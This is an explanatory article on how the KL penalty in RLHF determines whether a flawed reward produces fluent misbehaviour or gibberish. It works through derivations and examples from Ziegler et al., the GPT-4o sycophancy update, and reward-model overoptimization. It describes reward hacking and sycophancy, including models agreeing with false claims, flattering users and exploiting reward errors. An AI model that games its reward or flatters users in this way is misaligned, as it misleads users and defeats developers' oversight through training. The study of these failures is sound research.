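# How regularization decides whether a flawed training objective yields fluent misbehaviour or gibberish

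## What are a flawed objective and a regularized optimizer?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and similar assistants, to give answers that people prefer. Developers collect human judgments of a model's answers, train a second model to predict those judgments as a score, and then adjust the first model until its answers score higher. The objective is flawed in the sense that the score only approximates what the developers want. Optimizing hard for the score can produce bad answers that score well, so developers usually limit the optimization, a practice called regularization. The most common form in RLHF is a penalty for moving away from the model as it was before this stage of training.

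*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides training on preferences into three steps: train a model to follow instructions, fit a reward model to human preferences, and optimize the first model to score well on the second. Current assistants go through many more rounds of training, including reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, but these three steps are still the core of training on preferences.

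### From text to a score

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the next one. GPT-2, the OpenAI model behind the experiments that Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, ran on text, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

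π0(y|x) = π0(y₁|x) × π0(y₂|x, y₁) × … × π0(yₙ|x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

A three-token response whose tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 therefore has probability 0.01. The model learns these probabilities in pretraining, by predicting the next token across a very large body of text. Developers then usually fine-tune it on example answers. The resulting model gives a random string of words an extremely small but nonzero probability, and gives nearly all the probability to text that resembles what people write.

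The model at this starting point is the reference model, written π0, and the model that training changes is the policy, written π. Both are probability distributions over responses, and they are identical at the first step.

Next comes the score. People are not very good at giving a piece of text an absolute mark. Ziegler's group tried ratings from 1 to 10 and found that good raters used the scale differently and that scores drifted as training went on, so they asked people to pick the best of four responses instead. The more common arrangement today uses pairs. The reward model gives each response a number r(x, y), and the standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the difference between two numbers into a probability that a rater prefers one response to the other:

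P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)))

When two responses have equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater prefers either one is 50%. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. Developers fit the reward model by adjusting it to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. Only differences between scores matter, since adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the predictions.

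The human judgments underlying the objective are noisy. When Ziegler's group asked for the most positive of four story continuations, two hired labelers picked the same one 38% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. The researchers agreed with one another 62% of the time.

Reinforcement learning then repeats a loop many times. As OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes it, the model gets a prompt and writes responses, reward signals rate them, and an update makes the higher-rated responses more likely and the lower-rated ones less likely. Ziegler's group scored two million responses in a run but had at most 60,000 human labels to fit the reward model with, so the policy was mostly learning from the reward model's predictions of human labels.

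### Where the score goes wrong

Three quantities need separate names. The true reward is how good a response is by the designers' own standard, which training cannot measure directly. The proxy reward is the score that training maximizes; it may come from a reward model, or from something simpler, such as whether a program passes its tests. The reward error is the difference between them for a given response:

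reward error = proxy reward − true reward

An error in the objective does harm only when it favours some responses over others. An error that is the same for every response leaves all the comparisons between them unchanged.

Suppose a user writes that Sydney is the capital of Australia and asks for help with a quiz. One response goes along with the claim and writes the quiz, while another points out that the capital is Canberra before writing it. The designers would give the correction a 1 and the agreement a 0. If the raters like agreeable answers, the reward model may learn the opposite scores, an error of +1 on the agreement and −1 on the correction.

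Raters like this exist, though estimates of how common they are vary. The resulting behaviour is usually called sycophancy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) used GPT-4 to label 15,000 pairs of answers from a public preference dataset on 23 features, then used the labels to predict which answer the rater had chosen. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, though not always the best. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen, and no single feature changed the probability by more than about six percentage points.

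Later work has supported the effect and also narrowed it. In two experiments on advice about personal conflicts, reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 1,604 participants rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) measured how much more often the preferred answer in three preference datasets was the more agreeable of the two than the less agreeable. The margin was 10.6 percentage points in the dataset Sharma's group used, 8.6 in public votes from the Chatbot Arena website, and only 1.5 in a dataset built from raters in five countries. Much of this margin came from cases where the user was right and agreement was the correct response. But on invalid moral or interpersonal claims, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the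 more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while the five-country raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one. So the error is small on average but quite large for some kinds of claims, and a reward model fitted to such data can inherit it there.

### KL divergence and the training objective

To restrain the policy, developers need a measure of how far it has moved. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. In words: take the responses the policy actually produces, ask of each how many times more probable it is under the policy than under the reference model, take the logarithm, and average. As a formula, for a given prompt,

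KL(π‖π0) = Σ π(y|x) ln [π(y|x) / π0(y|x)]

where the sum runs over all possible responses. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. One nat corresponds to a factor of e, about 2.72: if the reference model gives an answer 37% of the time and the policy gives it every time, the divergence is one nat.

In the quiz example, suppose the reference model agrees with the user half the time and corrects the user half the time. A policy that agrees 90% of the time has a divergence of 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or 0.37 nats. A policy that always agrees has a divergence of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, which is the most that agreeing can produce. If the reference model agreed only once in a million times, a policy that always agreed would have a divergence of 13.8 nats. Divergence increases much more when a policy produces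 what the reference model almost never produces than when it drops something the reference model often does.

The standard training objective subtracts a multiple of this divergence from the expected proxy reward:

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π‖π0)

Here E stands for the average over prompts and the policy's own responses. The second term is the KL penalty, and its coefficient β sets how much the objective falls for each nat of divergence from the reference model. A large β keeps the policy near the reference model, while a small one lets it move further away to increase reward. According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations still used this penalty in 2026. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same objective and the same reason for it, which is that a policy trained on the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors.

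The table works the objective out for the quiz example, with the mistaken proxy scores of 1 for agreeing and 0 for correcting.

| Policy (agrees / corrects) | KL divergence, nats | Expected proxy reward | Expected true reward | J at β = 1 | J at β = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% / 50% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 73% / 27% | 0.11 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| 90% / 10% | 0.37 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.86 |
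| 100% / 0% | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.93 |

The best of these policies agrees 73% of the time at β = 1 and essentially always at β = 0.1. Neither setting restores the initial policy.

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) consider prompts where the user is wrong. They prove that if agreeing responses earn a higher average proxy reward than correcting ones, even gentle optimization (a large β) makes the policy agree with false claims more often. Even a slight gap in average reward determines the direction of the change, but the size also depends on how divided the reference model was between agreeing and correcting. A model that almost never agreed with the false claim barely changes. Under stronger optimization, the average gap predicts the change less reliably, because a few agreeing responses with extreme scores can outweigh the rest.

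In practice, β is often small. Ziegler's group scaled their reward model so that its scores on the reference model's text had a standard deviation of 1, and used β = 0.1 for summaries of news articles and 0.03 for summaries of Reddit posts. At 0.1, each nat of KL divergence lowers the objective by a tenth of a standard deviation of reward. For continuing stories, they instead varied β during training to bring the divergence near a target, which was 10 nats for cheerful continuations. Ten nats corresponds to a probability ratio of about 22,000 over a whole continuation, but continuations were 24 tokens long, so the ratio is only about 1.5 per token if spread evenly.

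The penalty changes the ideal policy even when the reward is perfect. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that without the penalty, the ideal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, whereas with it, the ideal policy is a reweighted version of π0.

Two other restraints are common. One is an entropy bonus, which adds α times the policy's entropy to the reward. Entropy is the average of −ln π(y|x), and it is largest when the policy spreads its probability evenly over many responses. The bonus doesn't depend on the reference model, so it rewards any kind of variety, readable or not.

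Early stopping ends training before the policy has fully maximized the proxy reward, often when a separate measure of quality stops improving. It limits how far the policy is optimized without changing the objective.

### Two ways to fail

In the quiz example, the true reward falls from the start because the example contains only the error. A real reward model is accurate in many respects, so true quality usually improves for a while before it declines. Overoptimization is the stage after that peak, where the proxy reward still rises while the true reward falls. Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized model earns a higher proxy reward on new prompts too, but the proxy is a flawed measure of quality. Overoptimization can also happen without training. Best-of-n sampling draws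 n responses from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward, which favours the same errors as n grows.

A gibberish failure is output that earns a high proxy reward but is visibly meaningless. For example, Ziegler's group trained a model, with no KL penalty, to write text that an automatic classifier would call positive. The model produced strings such as "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!", which the classifier rated 99.97% likely to be positive.

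A fluent failure is output or action that looks normal and capable but serves the wrong goal. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions, all in fluent English. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. Tests before release had generally looked good, and early users seemed to like the update. Training had included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which OpenAI thinks weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy. That was an early assessment, and the update combined several changes, so it is uncertain how much the new signal contributed.

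Many failures fall between these extremes. Lambert lists repeated text, sudden switches of language, and mathematical reasoning that a reader can follow to a badly wrong answer. The summarizers that Ziegler and colleagues trained with a KL penalty are nearer the fluent end. On news articles, they copied 98% of their sentences whole from the source. Labelers preferred these summaries to the human-written ones 84% of the time, perhaps because copying is quick to check and copied sentences are usually accurate. The summaries were readable and mostly true, but they were not the kind the researchers wanted.

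The same 2019 paper also reports that a model produced fluent obscene text after a coding error reversed the reward but left the pull towards natural language intact. One group, working with one family of models, had therefore seen nonsense, competent but dull text, and fluent obscenity. Because the flaws in the reward differed each time, comparing these results can't show how much of the difference came from the regularization. The comparison also leaves open what decides which failure appears when the error in the reward is the same.

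## Why does a KL penalty rule out gibberish but let fluent errors through?

Changing β alone, with the same reward and reference model, can move a policy from honest answers to fluent falsehoods and then to nonsense. The policy that maximizes J has an exact formula, which explains why these behaviours appear in that order.

### The policy that maximizes the objective

Fix one prompt, drop x from the notation, and suppose that the policy can be any distribution over responses. The task is to choose the probabilities π(y) that maximize

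J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln [π(y) / π0(y)]

while adding up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the derivation step by step. Add a term λ(Σ π(y) − 1) to the objective, where λ is a Lagrange multiplier, the standard device for maximizing under a constraint. Then set the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero:

r(y) − β (ln [π(y) / π0(y)] + 1) + λ = 0

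Solving for ln π(y) gives ln π0(y) + r(y)/β plus a constant that is the same for every response. Taking exponentials,

π*(y) = π0(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z = Σ π0(y) exp(r(y)/β) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The best policy is the reference model with each response's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

A zero derivative doesn't by itself prove that this is the maximum. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, closes the gap with an identity that holds for every policy:

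J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π‖π*)

The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the second is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique best policy. Maximizing J is the same as minimizing the policy's divergence from π*, a fixed target that the reward, the reference model and β together determine.

Physicists have long known this formula as the Gibbs distribution, with β as the temperature. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), control theorists derived it for KL costs in the 2000s, and language-model researchers largely rediscovered it. In the quiz example, the formula gives a best policy at β = 1 that agrees with probability e/(e + 1), the 73% in the earlier table.

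### The price of an unlikely output

Nobody can compute Z for a real model, since it is a sum over every possible response. It cancels, however, when one divides the probability of one response by that of another. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, a paper on image generators, write the result as a ratio:

π*(a) / π*(b) = [π0(a) / π0(b)] × exp([r(a) − r(b)] / β)

Let g be a good answer and b a bad one. Write the proxy reward as r(y) = t(y) + ε(y), where t is the true reward and ε the reward error. Taking logarithms, the bad answer becomes more common than the good one exactly when

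[ε(b) − ε(g)] − [t(g) − t(b)] > β [ln π0(g) − ln π0(b)]

The left side is the bad answer's extra proxy reward, which is what it gains from the error minus what it loses in true quality. The right side is β times the log-probability lost when the policy prefers that answer. The policy therefore prefers the bad answer only if the left side is larger.

The KL penalty filters errors by how unlikely the output is under the reference model π0, regardless of how harmful it is. The true reward matters only through the proxy reward, so two bad answers with the same proxy score and the same probability under π0 are treated the same, even if one is an empty compliment and the other a dangerous dose of a medicine.

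The KL penalty on gibberish is very large. Tokens picked at random from GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 have an average log-probability of −10.8 nats or lower under any language model, because no model can give every token more than an equal share of the probability. Twenty such tokens have a total log-probability of about −216 nats on average, or lower, so at β = 0.1 the string needs a reward nearly 22 higher than that of an answer the reference model gives readily. A falsehood that the reference model produces one time in twenty has a log-probability of about −3 nats and needs an advantage of only about 0.3.

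The KL penalty on gibberish is still finite, because a language model gives every string some probability. The reward for gibberish can therefore always outweigh the penalty if β is small enough or the reward is large enough. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes in defining the penalty that the divergence would be infinite if the reference model gave an output zero probability. No finite reward could then make up for it.

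A KL penalty discourages a good output as much as a bad one that is equally unlikely under the reference model. Suppose the reference model finds a correct proof once in a million attempts, and the reward is 1 for a correct proof and 0 otherwise. The policy will produce a correct proof more than half the time only if β is below 1/13.8, or about 0.072. He et al. consider this a flaw and apply the penalty selectively. Their method penalizes only images that the proxy reward ranks much higher than two other reward models do. They found that penalizing about 10% of samples was enough to prevent overoptimization. This rule targets signs of reward error directly, though it would presumably miss an error that all three reward models share.

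### Three kinds of answer

Suppose, for illustration, that honest answers to a prompt make up 0.95 of the reference model's output and have a proxy reward of 1.0. Flattering falsehoods make up 0.05 and have a proxy reward of 1.5. One kind of gibberish has a proxy reward of 8 and probability e^−200, roughly that of a particular string of 18 or 19 random tokens. The true reward is 1 for honest answers and 0 for the rest, so the expected true reward equals the share of honest answers.

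| β | Honest | Falsehood | Gibberish | KL divergence, nats | Expected proxy reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference model | 95% | 5% | about 0 | 0 | 1.03 |
| 1 | 92% | 8% | about 0 | 0.01 | 1.04 |
| 0.2 | 61% | 39% | about 0 | 0.5 | 1.20 |
| 0.1 | 11% | 89% | about 0 | 2.3 | 1.44 |
| 0.05 | 0.1% | 99.9% | about 0 | 3.0 | 1.50 |
| 0.03 | about 0 | about 0 | about 100% | 200 | 8.00 |

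Honest answers are the most common output as long as β is above about 0.17. This threshold is the extra reward for falsehoods, 0.5, divided by the difference in log-probability between honest answers and falsehoods under the reference model, ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94. Falsehoods are the most common output from there down to about 0.033. Below that, gibberish overtakes them, because its reward is 6.5 higher than theirs and its log-probability under the reference model is 197 nats lower. At β = 0.1, near the middle of this range, falsehoods make up 89% of the output with a divergence of only 2.3 nats, while gibberish is still less likely than a falsehood by a factor of e^132.

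As β falls, the policy starts shifting to falsehoods at once and does so gradually, but it switches to gibberish abruptly. At β = 0.2, honest answers still lead, but falsehoods have already grown from 5% to 39%. Gibberish makes up about 0.3% of the output at β = 0.034 and 99.8% at β = 0.032. Someone who lowers β in small steps and reads samples along the way would therefore see the policy worsen slowly for a long time, with no hint that gibberish was coming.

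The falsehoods are fluent because, if they all have the same reward, the formula multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, leaving their relative probabilities as they were in π0. The policy therefore produces the reference model's falsehoods, in the same style and variety, only more often. Dymetman proves the general version for rewards that are either 0 or 1. As β approaches zero, the optimum approaches the reference model conditioned on passing the check, and the divergence approaches −ln p, where p is the reference model's pass rate. If the check wrongly passes some bad answers, they make up the same share of passing answers as they did in the reference model.

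The middle band, where falsehoods dominate, exists only if falsehoods gain more reward than gibberish per nat of log-probability given up. Measured against honest answers, the gain in the example is 0.17 per nat for falsehoods and 0.035 for gibberish. If the falsehoods scored only 1.1, they would gain 0.034 per nat and never be the most common output, so the policy would pass directly from honest answers to gibberish at β = 0.035. Making falsehoods rarer in the reference model has a limited effect, because the log-probability given up grows only with the logarithm of their rarity. At a tenth of their original frequency, falsehoods that score 1.5 still make up 43% of the output at β = 0.1.

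### What the prices look like in real reward models

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) measured how improbable one piece of high-reward gibberish is under a reference model, Llama 2-chat. They ran an automated search that changes tokens to find the 133-token string that Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, would score highest. The best string they found had a reward of 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for text from Llama 2-chat. The string's log-probability under Llama 2-chat was about −1,340 nats, or about −10 per token.

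They then asked what a policy would gain by producing this string 1% of the time and otherwise behaving like the reference model. The divergence would be 0.01 × (1,340 + ln 0.01), or 13.35 nats, and the average reward would rise by about 0.02. (The paper prints 0.0257, but its subtraction gives 0.019. The printed value would be right if the reference model's average were −0.33.) This would raise the reward net of the KL penalty only if β were below about 0.0014, roughly a twentieth of the smallest coefficient mentioned earlier for Ziegler's group, although the two reward scales differ. With the same divergence, a policy could do far better by always giving answers that the reward model ranks in the top 1 in 630,000 of the reference model's answers.

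This result comes from one reward model and one search method, and Kwa's group note that they could not search every possible string. A string with a far higher score would change the calculation. Their theorems concern rewards with errors so extreme that producing such outputs even very rarely raises the average reward by more than the KL penalty. Starling's scores for ordinary Llama text were close to normally distributed and showed no sign of such extremes.

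More recently, Shapira and colleagues studied a fluent error, agreement with a user's wrong answer. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each, and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average score. In best-of-n sampling, agreement became more common as n grew on prompts where the reward favoured it, and less common on prompts where the reward favoured correction. The researchers had instructed a model to agree or correct when generating the scored responses, so the 30–40% describes the reward and not how readily a model would agree unprompted. But agreeing with a user takes no unusual words, and the best-of-n result confirms that ordinary sampling produces such answers.

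Shapira's group also derive the smallest change to the reward that stops optimization from increasing agreement. It subtracts a fixed amount from the reward of every agreeing response, just enough to cancel the advantage of agreeing. In the three-way example the amount is 0.5, and falsehoods return to about 5% of the output at any β large enough to keep gibberish out, so the KL penalty is no longer needed to keep answers honest. But training this way requires a detector of agreement with false claims, and a policy can learn to exploit the detector's mistakes too.

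### The reference model as a prior

Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula for π* as Bayes' rule, the rule for updating beliefs on evidence. The reference model is the prior, which gives the probability of each text before the reward is considered. The factor exp(r(y)/β) is the evidence, and π* is the posterior.

Korbak's group make the Bayesian reading literal by introducing a yes-or-no variable that stands for optimality. The probability of "yes" given a text y is exp(r(y)), where the reward r(y) never exceeds zero. If r(y) is the logarithm of the probability that y is inoffensive, the posterior is the distribution of the reference model's texts given that they are inoffensive. They show that maximizing J with β = 1 amounts to variational inference, a standard method that fits a manageable distribution to a posterior. Other values of β only rescale the reward.

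In these terms, the prior odds in the example are 19 to 1 for an honest answer over a falsehood. At β = 0.1, the reward counts as evidence of e^5, or 148 to 1, for the falsehood, so the posterior odds favour it by 7.8 to 1. The evidence for gibberish over a falsehood is e^65 to 1, but the prior odds against gibberish are e^197 to 1. A flawed reward is misleading evidence, and lowering β gives it more weight. The prior that people write in sentences is strong enough to outweigh that evidence, but the prior that they don't flatter is much too weak.

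Without a KL penalty, moving probability to a higher-scoring response always raises the objective, so the optimal policy puts all its probability on the top-scoring response. Korbak's group call this distribution collapse and distinguish it from reward errors and insufficient exploration. Even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly and the policy had tried every possible story, the optimal policy would still write the single best story every time.

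Korbak's group partly accept that only the single best output matters for a translation or a summary, but they would still keep the whole distribution, because it lets people measure how uncertain the model is and because a language model's single most likely output is often poor. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the collapse to the same cause and describes the KL penalty as an opposing force that needs careful tuning. It proposes dividing each output's reward by that output's probability, so that the policy produces outputs in proportion to their rewards.

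Collapse and gibberish are therefore separate problems. A collapsed policy repeats the top-scoring response, which is an excellent answer if the reward is perfect. But that response is the highest scorer among all possible strings, nearly all of which nobody would ever write, so with a flawed reward it may well rank first because of an error, as the gibberish does in the example.

A policy trained with a weak KL penalty can be readable and still produce nearly the same output every time, so the Bayesian claim that the penalty preserves the reference model's diversity as well as its fluency needs qualifying. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* shows that in common settings, such as a small β or correct answers with equal rewards, the target distribution itself tends to be concentrated. By the odds formula, two correct solutions with equal rewards keep their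 original ratio, so if one was 1,000 times rarer than the other, it remains so. At β = 0.01, a reward difference of only 0.1 multiplies the odds by about 22,000.

### How far real training follows the formula

In training runs by Bai and colleagues in 2022, reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. Korbak's group mention this pattern, but their account did not explain it. The formula gives the same relationship if scores under the reference model follow a normal distribution. With a standard deviation of σ, the optimal policy gains σ²/β in average reward at a divergence of σ²/(2β²), so the gain is σ times the square root of twice the divergence. This is some evidence that the formula describes moderate optimization reasonably well.

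This describes the optimal policy, but training may end elsewhere. Dymetman notes that the neural network may be unable to represent π*, or the training algorithm may fail to find the best policy the network can represent. A toy experiment with 27 possible three-token sequences illustrates the first problem. A sequence earns a reward of 1 if its first and last tokens match, which happens about 35% of the time under the reference model. The policy chooses its last token based only on the middle one, so it cannot represent the rule directly. At β = 0.2 it put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat a single token, and at β = 0.1 it put 97% on just one of them. The ideal policy would have spread its output over all nine valid sequences. Dymetman also reports collapse at small β even when the policy could represent the ideal one, apparently because the early steps of training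 favoured validity so strongly.

Gibberish is also hard to reach, because a policy learns only from responses it samples. In the worked example, gibberish dominates the optimum at β = 0.03, but the chance of seeing it even once in two million samples from the reference model is about e^−185. Training can reach it only through a series of intermediate outputs, each of which is likely enough to be sampled and scores higher than the last. Such routes exist, since Ziegler's group got nonsense when it trained without a penalty. The threshold of 0.033 is therefore best read as the point below which the penalty no longer prevents gibberish. Whether the policy then produces any depends on whether training finds such a route.

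The code may also implement a different penalty from the one in the objective. There are too many possible responses to compute the divergence between whole responses exactly, so programs estimate it from the policy's samples. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compared four common ways to use such estimates, training models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. Only subtracting the log-ratio ln(π/π0) from the reward gave the correct gradient on average. Putting the same log-ratio in the loss function, which training minimizes directly, produces a gradient that averages to zero, so it amounts to no penalty, whatever the value of β. Several of those runs were unstable.

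Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular algorithm for training on checkable problems, uses a different KL estimator in its loss. Shah and colleagues write out the estimator's average gradient, which is the token-by-token gradient of KL(π0‖π), the usual divergence with the two distributions exchanged. The usual divergence mainly penalizes a policy for producing what the reference model almost never produces, while the exchanged one penalizes it for dropping what the reference model does produce. If a policy gives half its probability to nonsense and otherwise copies π0, its exchanged divergence is at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however improbable the nonsense is under π0.

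In the worked example, applying the exchanged penalty to whole responses with β = 0.1 would make about 99% of the optimal output gibberish, whereas the usual penalty gives 89% falsehoods. GRPO's version was stable in Shah's experiments, but those experiments used a program to compare the final answer with the correct one, so gibberish earned no reward.

The KL penalty also depends on length. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026), which proposes a way to train reasoning without labelled answers, proves that when text departs from the reference model by at least a fixed amount at a constant fraction of positions, the KL divergence grows at least in proportion to length. The reward is often a single number for the whole response and need not grow with length, so it is less likely to offset the penalty for long gibberish than for short gibberish. A fluent falsehood may depart from the reference model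 at only one point, such as an opening "Yes, that's right", after which everything follows naturally. A flattering answer of 500 tokens may then incur no larger a penalty than one of 20. By the same reasoning, the penalty does little to prevent small amounts of nonsense. Adding one random token to a good answer increases the KL divergence by about 11 nats, so if the reward model gives half a point for it, the token improves the overall objective at any β below about 0.046.

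The effect of a given β depends on the scale of the reward and the behaviour of the reference model. Dymetman calculates the β needed for 90% of outputs to pass a check with rewards of 0 and 1. It is 0.23 if the reference model passes 10% of the time and 0.45 if it passes half the time. Scale matters because only the ratio r/β appears in the formula, so multiplying every reward by 5 has the same effect as dividing β by 5. In the worked example, that would change the output of the policy at β = 0.1 from mostly flattery to almost entirely gibberish.

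## What happened when the KL penalty was removed, replaced or kept under a reversed reward?

Without a KL penalty, nothing penalizes text for being unlikely, so a policy should learn to produce gibberish wherever gibberish scores highest and training can reach it. Lambert describes overoptimization in RLHF as producing models that "output nonsensical text". Experiments often show this result, but some policies stay readable without a penalty, and adding one doesn't always prevent failure.

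### GPT-2 and a sentiment score

The best-known case, from 2019, used a reward simple enough to compute exactly. Ziegler and colleagues trained a small classifier to tell positive Amazon reviews from negative ones, and used the log-odds it assigned to "positive" as the reward. The reference model was GPT-2 fine-tuned on BookCorpus, a collection of books, so it wrote story prose. Each prompt was an excerpt of 32 to 64 tokens, and the policy added 24 more.

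This reward doesn't measure whether the text makes sense. The same was true when people supplied the judgments, because the instructions told labelers to choose the most positive and happy continuation. According to the paper, the researchers relied on the KL term to keep the text coherent and on topic. Removing the penalty therefore removed the only part of the objective meant to keep the text readable.

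Ziegler's group trained two policies without the KL penalty, one with nothing in its place and one with an entropy bonus aimed at 30 nats, the entropy of an even choice among about ten trillion strings. Both policies wrote gibberish, with an average score of about +8.0, the 99.97% mentioned earlier. In all six printed samples, the policy with nothing in the penalty's place produced the "These These These" line quoted earlier, although the three prompts came from a love story, a quarrel about clothes and a conversation about a plane explosion. The policy with the entropy bonus varied its output more, but kept recombining a small stock of fragments such as "Liam", "instantly" and "Love this ride". The added variety didn't make the text coherent, because an entropy bonus doesn't favour likely text over unlikely text.

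The paper also includes samples from a policy trained on the same classifier with the KL penalty. Asked to continue a passage about a local politician, the policy wrote "He was a real hero to the people in town." In another sample, set at a police station, an officer looks up with a friendly smile. Because the reward is the same, these samples bring the paper closest to a controlled comparison of training with and without the penalty, though the printed prompts differ and the samples are few.

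The reward error is still visible in the fluent samples. In a tense scene between two characters called Gunnar and Ailia, one continuation reads "I love this. I love this whole room." That sounds more like a customer review than a novel, which fits a classifier trained on Amazon reviews. The researchers trained another policy on 5,000 human comparisons instead of the classifier, again with a KL penalty. Labelers preferred its continuations to those of the classifier-trained policy 77% of the time.

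Between these extremes, Ziegler's group varied how far a smaller GPT-2 could move from the reference model. As the divergence grew, the reward rose and the samples became less natural. The group also compared the policies with the ideal one, π*, whose reward they estimated by drawing many continuations from the reference model and reweighting them by exp(r/β). After two million training samples, the policies fell well short of the ideal, though longer training closed most of the gap. At larger divergences, the estimate would have needed an impractical number of samples. The comparison therefore supports the formula at moderate divergence but doesn't show at what divergence a real policy starts producing gibberish.

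A fixed β also didn't reliably select a point on this range. Runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, so the researchers adjusted β during training. They raised β by up to 2% per update when the divergence was above its target, and lowered it in the same way when the divergence was below it.

### Two wrong signs

The fluent obscene text mentioned earlier came from a code change that introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. The paper's single paragraph on the incident explains that this would usually have produced incoherent text, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty.

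To see why two reversals could leave the text fluent, start from the quantity that the group's training maximized for each continuation:

R = r − β ln(π/π0)

The objective J is the average of R over the policy's output. The paper's explanation makes sense if "the reward" means R, the whole sum. It is puzzling if "the reward" means r alone, because reversing only r leaves the penalty intact and should give fluent text straight away. The possible combinations are as follows.

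| Signs reversed | What training maximizes | Expected text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | E[r] − β KL | Fluent and cheerful |
| KL term only | E[r] + β KL | Incoherent |
| Whole sum R | −E[r] + β KL | Incoherent |
| KL term, then the whole sum | −E[r] − β KL | Fluent, and as bad as possible by the labelers' standard |

A plus sign in front of the KL divergence turns the penalty into a reward for unlikely text. Twenty-four random tokens have a log-probability of about −260 nats or lower under GPT-2. At β = 0.1, a policy that always wrote one such string would gain at least 26 points, which sentiment could hardly match, since the scores of ordinary GPT-2 text have a standard deviation of 1. If the bug reversed the sign of the KL term and then the sign of the whole sum, the KL term returned to its original sign and only r stayed reversed.

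This is a reconstruction from a terse account. Jai and Writer (2024) arrive at the same reconstruction in *The True Story of How GPT-2 Became Maximally Lewd*, the script of an animated video, and note that OpenAI never revealed the exact details. OpenAI's own summary of the research, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), repeats the account almost word for word and adds nothing about the code.

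With the signs in the last row, the ideal policy is proportional to π0(y) exp(−r(y)/β). This differs from a normal run only in the sign of the reward. The reference model and the penalty are the same, so the text should be about as fluent as usual.

The policy's output was sexually explicit even when the prompt was innocent. The instructions had told labelers to treat such text as strongly negative and never to choose it, even if it was cheerful. A reward model fitted to their choices would give it very low scores, and the reversed sign made those scores very high. No subtle reward error was involved, and training favoured explicit text more strongly when the reward model was more reliable at giving it low scores. Explicit prose was probably not very unlikely under the reference model, since the paper's samples of that model's fiction include love scenes.

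The researchers were asleep while the model trained and noticed the problem only after training had finished. They suggest that a mechanism like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker on an assembly line stop production, could have prevented it by allowing a labeler to halt the run. This implies that labelers were seeing the text during training but could not stop it. Jai and Writer add that the labelers' low ratings would have made matters worse, because each one taught the reward model more about what to score low, and the reversed sign turned those low scores into high rewards. This is plausible if the group was still retraining the reward model during the run, as it did in some experiments.

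The paper gives no samples or measurements from the run, so the only evidence of how fluent the text was is the researchers' description of it as "not gibberish but maximally bad output". They contrast this with the incoherence they would normally expect from a flipped reward, and the KL term accounts for the difference.

### Summaries that copied

The same group's summarizers also went wrong without a bug, with the KL penalty on throughout. The news summarizer described earlier copied 98% of its sentences whole and beat human-written summaries 84% of the time. Another, trained on Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset, copied 71% of its sentences, and labelers preferred its summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time.

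OpenAI reports that its researchers disagreed with the labelers and found the human summaries accurate and better at capturing the overall message. The labelers also preferred a program that copies the first three sentences of the source. It beat the human-written summaries 97% of the time on Reddit and 89% on news, and it narrowly beat the trained policies.

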